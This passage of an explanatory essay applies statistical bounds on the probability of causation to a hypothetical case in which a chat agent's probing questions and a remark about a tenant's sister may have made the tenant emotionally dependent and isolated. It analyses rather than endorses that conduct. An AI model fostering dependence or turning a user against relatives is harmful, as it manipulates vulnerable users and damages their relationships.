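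*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the difference with Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. Those two figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take a tablet. Once she has taken it and recovered, she can't tell from them whether the headache would have gone anyway.

### The probability of necessity

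A trial might find that 30% of tenants become dependent with a probing agent and 20% with a plain one. One explanation is that, of every 100 tenants, 20 would become dependent with either agent and 10 only with the probing one. In that case, 10 of every 30 dependent tenants in the probing group would have avoided dependence with the plain agent. Another explanation is that 30 would become dependent only with the probing agent and 20 others only with the plain one, in which case all 30 would have avoided it. A larger trial couldn't separate these possibilities, because both produce the same results and nobody can live through the same evening with both agents.

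The probability of necessity is the chance that a state would not have arisen without the agent's moves, given that both occurred. It is one third in the first case and 1 in the second. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as

PN = Pr(Y(a′) = 0 | A = a, Y = 1)

where Y = 1 means that the user is in the vulnerable state, *a* stands for the agent's moves and *a′* for the baseline. If a randomised trial finds a risk of p₁ with the moves and p₀ with the baseline, then

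max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

If the dependence rate is 30%, compared with 20% under the baseline, the lower bound is 0.10/0.30, or one third, and the upper bound is 0.30/0.30 = 1. If the rates are 90% and 30%, the bounds are 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67 and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. The upper bound is below 1 because only 70 in 100 tenants would not become dependent under the baseline, so at least 20 of the 90 would have become dependent anyway. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these intervals without more data or assumptions.

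Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − p₀/p₁, so it exceeds 0.5 when the moves more than double the risk. Some courts have required doubling, and Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, cite a Californian case about silicone breast implants as an example. But a smaller increase doesn't refute causation. In the first example, the risk rises by only half, and the probability of necessity could still be 1. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, adds that a court must weigh the lower bound alongside all the other evidence.

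The bounds also assume that the tenant resembles the people in the trial, who didn't choose their agent. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how much choice can matter. It concerns the death of a Mr A, who had taken a drug voluntarily. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which gives a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability of necessity. Among people who decided for themselves, half took the drug. Of those who took it, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it. The deaths among those who avoided it amount to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, the entire death rate without the drug in the trial. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability of necessity for Mr A is 1.

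A company that has both trial results and records of users who picked their own agent could do the same calculation, but a small change in the data can change the result a lot. If 15 in 1,000 people who didn't get the drug in the trial had died, instead of 14, the lower bound for Mr A would be zero.

### When the agent also protects people

Investigators often assume that the exposure never protects anyone, which statisticians call monotonicity. The probability of necessity then equals its lower bound, one third in the first example and 0.67 in the second. Without that assumption, if the agent protects a share *q* of users who would have become dependent under the baseline, the probability is

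PN = (p₁ − p₀ + q) / p₁

For given trial results, the more people an agent protects from dependence, the more likely it is to have caused the dependence of a user who became dependent after using it. If 30% of people become dependent with the agent and 20% without it, that probability is one third when the agent protects no one and rises to a half when it protects one user in twenty.

The assumption is fairly plausible for the remark about the sister, although even that might provoke a stubborn tenant into ringing her. It is implausible for an agent that also comforts people, since the same sympathetic questions may calm one user and upset another. Kirk and colleagues found no average difference in emotional health between warm and cold agents after a month. That is consistent with agents that affected nobody, but also with a warm agent that helped as many people as it harmed. A trial showing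 that the agent lowers the average risk would refute the assumption, but no trial result can confirm it.

A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) recommends considering whether the two possible outcomes are positively related. Here, that would mean tenants who become dependent on one agent are at least as likely as other tenants to become dependent on the other. Under this assumption, at least 20% of the tenants who became dependent in the first example would have become dependent anyway, so the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.8. In the second example, the interval narrows to 0.67–0.70.

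### What the user's traits add

Averages combine people who react differently, so information about this tenant can narrow the interval. Dawid, Musio and Murtas give an example whose figures can also describe tenants. Suppose half of the tenants have had a recent break-up. Of these, 60% become dependent with the agent and 12% with the baseline. Of the others, 12% become dependent with the agent and 24% with the baseline.

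| What the investigator knows | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Only the overall risks (36% and 18%) | 0.50 |
| The risks in each half, but not which half the tenant belongs to | 0.67 |
| The tenant has had a recent break-up | 0.80 |
| The tenant has not | 0 |

The upper bound is 1 in every row. The second row has a higher lower bound than the first because, in the overall figures, the protection in one half offsets some of the harm in the other.

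An agent can lower the average risk and still cause most of the cases that occur. In an example by Zhang, Wang and Miao, an exposure raises the risk from 10% to 40% in half the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half, so the overall risk falls from 45% to 25%. Of the 25 people affected in every 100 exposed, at least 15 would have been fine without the exposure, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.6.

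The interval for one person can also lie outside the interval for people in general. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, imagine a vaccine and ask how likely it is that a person would survive with it and die without it. The probability is between 0.1 and 0.5 for people in general, but between 0.55 and 0.75 for people of one particular ancestry. The trait used to define such a group has to be something the exposure couldn't have changed, such as a break-up in the spring rather than distress halfway through the chat.

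In real data, traits have narrowed the bounds less than in these examples. Zhang, Wang and Miao reanalysed a trial in which 233 surgical patients gargled with either sugar water or liquorice to prevent a sore throat. Four traits, including body mass index and earlier pain, narrowed the bounds by only 4% to 9%. Four hours after surgeons removed the breathing tube, the estimated lower bound on the probability that the sugar water was to blame was 0.58, but the 95% confidence interval started at 0.42. When groups are small, chance will also make an agent look harmful for some combinations of traits and protective for others, and the formula counts only the apparent harm. The new estimation method deals with this by assuming that few people belong to groups in which the true effect is close to zero.

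Loneliness and distress come in degrees, but the basic formula allows only two outcomes. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a single formula for the narrowest possible bounds with any number of treatments and outcome levels. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) shows how traits and intermediate steps can tighten such bounds.

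But assuming that nobody is protected no longer answers every question. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applied the equivalent assumption to people with high incomes after job training. The chance that they would have earned less without the training was 0.17, but the chance that they would have earned nothing could only be narrowed to between 0 and 0.17. Likewise, an investigator might be able to estimate the chance that a tenant who scored 8 out of 10 for loneliness would have been less lonely with another agent, but not the chance that they would have scored 3.

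### "Produced or already present" can be a false choice

Suppose the risk of becoming dependent is 5% for users with neither a prior low mood nor exposure to the agent's moves, 10% with the moves only, 15% with the low mood only, and 40% with both. For users with both, removing the moves would cut the risk from 40% to 15%, so 25/40 = 62.5% of that risk depends on the moves. Removing the low mood would cut it to 10%, so 30/40 = 75% depends on the mood.

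The two shares add up to 137.5% because cases that need both causes count towards both shares. The simplest reading is that, of the 40 dependent users in every 100, 5 would have become dependent anyway, 5 needed only the moves, 10 needed only the low mood, and 20 needed both. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes dividing cases by combination of causes, which makes the shares add up to 100%. Here the shares would be 12.5% for neither cause, 12.5% for the moves alone, 25% for the low mood alone and 50% for the two together.

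*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a dispute over an unpublished paper from the 1970s that attributed up to 40% of cancer to people's work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet and alcohol and replied that much less than 40% was left. The subtraction is invalid because one case can depend on both smoking and work. Similarly, a developer who shows that 75% of the tenant's risk depended on low mood hasn't shown that the agent's share is at most 25%.

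In this example, the prior low mood strengthens the case against the agent. The moves account for half the risk among users without low mood (5 of 10 percentage points) and 62.5% of the risk among users with it. If the two effects had simply added together, the risk with both would be 20%, and the moves would account for only a quarter of it. The tenant's prior low mood could therefore support either side, depending on how strongly it interacts with the moves.

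The cause that looks decisive also depends on what a study varies. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of chicken whose legs turn yellow when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will put the colour down to genes, while one who keeps only that breed and varies the corn will put it down to diet. Similarly, the comparison of Reddit users who all talked to the same agents would tend to make the users' own traits look decisive, while a trial that gives similar people different agents would tend to make the agent look decisive.

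The two causes need not act at the same time. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give the example of a person who smokes at 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45, and gets a cancer that needed both. A break-up in the spring and a remark months later could combine in the same way. Pearce and Greenland also warn that we can't tell from group risks how individuals respond. Even if the risks from two causes simply add up, some people may have needed both causes, provided that others would have been affected by either one alone.

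*Attributing effects to interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) separates out the part of a population-wide effect that comes from interaction. Suppose the agent's moves raise the risk by 25 percentage points for the 20% of users with a prior low mood and by 5 points for everyone else. The average increase is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points. It would be 5 points if nobody had low mood, so the other 4 come from the interaction. This simple split requires the moves to be independent of prior low mood, and they aren't if the agent mostly probes people who seem low.

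An agent may also make a state occur earlier than it otherwise would have. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all. If the agent made some tenants dependent in October, but they would have become dependent by Christmas anyway, a comparison at Christmas would show no extra cases, although the agent had affected every one of those tenants.

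### A checklist for the tenant's evening

An investigator of the tenant's case would want five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Would strengthen the case against the agent | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| An early measure | Loneliness of 3 before the first message and 6 at the end | Loneliness of 6 before the first message |
| Order of events | The tenant first writes off the sister after the remark, and then stops ringing her | The tenant had told a friend the same thing that morning |
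| Replay from the tenth message | Far fewer simulated tenants become dependent when the agent says it can't know why the sister stopped ringing | The share is the same in both branches |
| Trial evidence on such remarks | A large effect on people with a recent break-up | No effect on people like the tenant |
| Outside events | Nothing happened during the forty-minute gap | The landlord emailed about eviction |

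An early measure can show whether there is any rise to explain. If the tenant's loneliness was already 6, there was no rise, and the agent got the tenant to express it or at most kept it from easing. Nobody asked the tenant for a rating, so the investigator would have to look for messages to friends or earlier chats. "Fine, if a bit tired" is poor evidence of contentment from someone who only wanted a letter.

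The order of events rules out some explanations. In the ninth message, before the remark about the sister, the tenant wrote that the agent was easier to talk to than people. The remark therefore can't have caused that preference, though the earlier questions and sympathy could have. The remark could have contributed to the tenant's later statement, "I've got nobody else, just you".

What happened after the remark is also evidence. If the remark worked by turning the tenant against the sister, the tenant must have believed it and kept away from her. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) shows that a missing step can rule a cause out, while steps that did occur usually add only modest support. In its example, 121 dominoes stand in a row, and each almost always knocks over the next. Someone knocked over the first, and the last is down. The probability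 that the first brought down the last is at least 0.461. Finding the second domino down raises that bound to 0.463, and finding the middle one down raises it to 0.501. If the domino checked is still standing, the bound falls to zero. A missing step rules the cause out completely when the cause could have worked only through that step.

So proving that the tenant read the remark is hardly worthwhile. It is much more informative to find out whether they rang the sister the next day, because a warm call would rule out the explanation that the remark worked by cutting her off. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio also find that knowing a person's traits usually helps more than knowing the intermediate steps, so there is reason to look into the break-up before going through the transcript line by line.

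An investigator can take the risks for the formula from trial evidence. In the invented figures for users with low mood, the risk is 40% with the moves and 15% without them, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.625. Real figures would have to come from a trial of this kind of remark, not one that compared a warm agent with a cold one.

An outside event also raises the risk under the baseline. If 60% of tenants who get an eviction email become dependent that evening with the actual agent and 50% do with the baseline agent, the probability of necessity lies between 0.17 and 0.83. That is much weaker evidence that the agent caused the dependence than a range of 0.625 to 1, but it doesn't rule it out.

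Medical investigators weigh outside causes in a similar way. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* describes a patient who had a heart infection after dental surgery. The investigators compared the risk among the practice's patients, 14 cases in 3,756, with the risk from other causes such as age and valve disease. This comparison works better when the possible causes are alternatives than when they act together, and an eviction email might have made the tenant receptive to the remark.

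### Replaying one named person

The replay alone gives a range for the probability of necessity, not a single figure, though it is the most tempting item on the list because it seems to answer the question directly. In the earlier invented replay, 42% of simulated tenants became dependent with the remark and 30% without it. Even if simulated tenants reacted exactly as people do, these results would put the probability between 0.29 and 1. Reusing the Gumbel random numbers would produce a single figure, but only by assuming that chance works the same way in the tenant as in the program.

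The result also describes everyone else who fits the profile. Thousands of people have been through a break-up, have a distant sister and sleep badly, and some of them would have laughed at the remark. In ordinary statistics too, Dawid, Musio and Murtas argue, comparison data can inform a judgement about Ann only if they come from people who respond as she does and about whom the analyst knows essentially the same things.

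To replay this tenant, the investigator would need a model that predicts how the tenant would react if the agent made a different move, not just one that imitates the tenant's spelling and humour. The investigator would have to build the model only from chats before that evening, to avoid look-ahead bias. They could hold back some of those chats and check whether the model predicts how differently the tenant responded to alarming and reassuring messages.

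Most people's records probably contain too little for this check. The tenant may never have received an alarming remark about a relative before, and the five old posts used to simulate each Reddit user in the study by Shimgekar and colleagues would be far too few. Without the check, a replay in the tenant's voice may sway a jury more than a table of trial results, even though it is weaker evidence.
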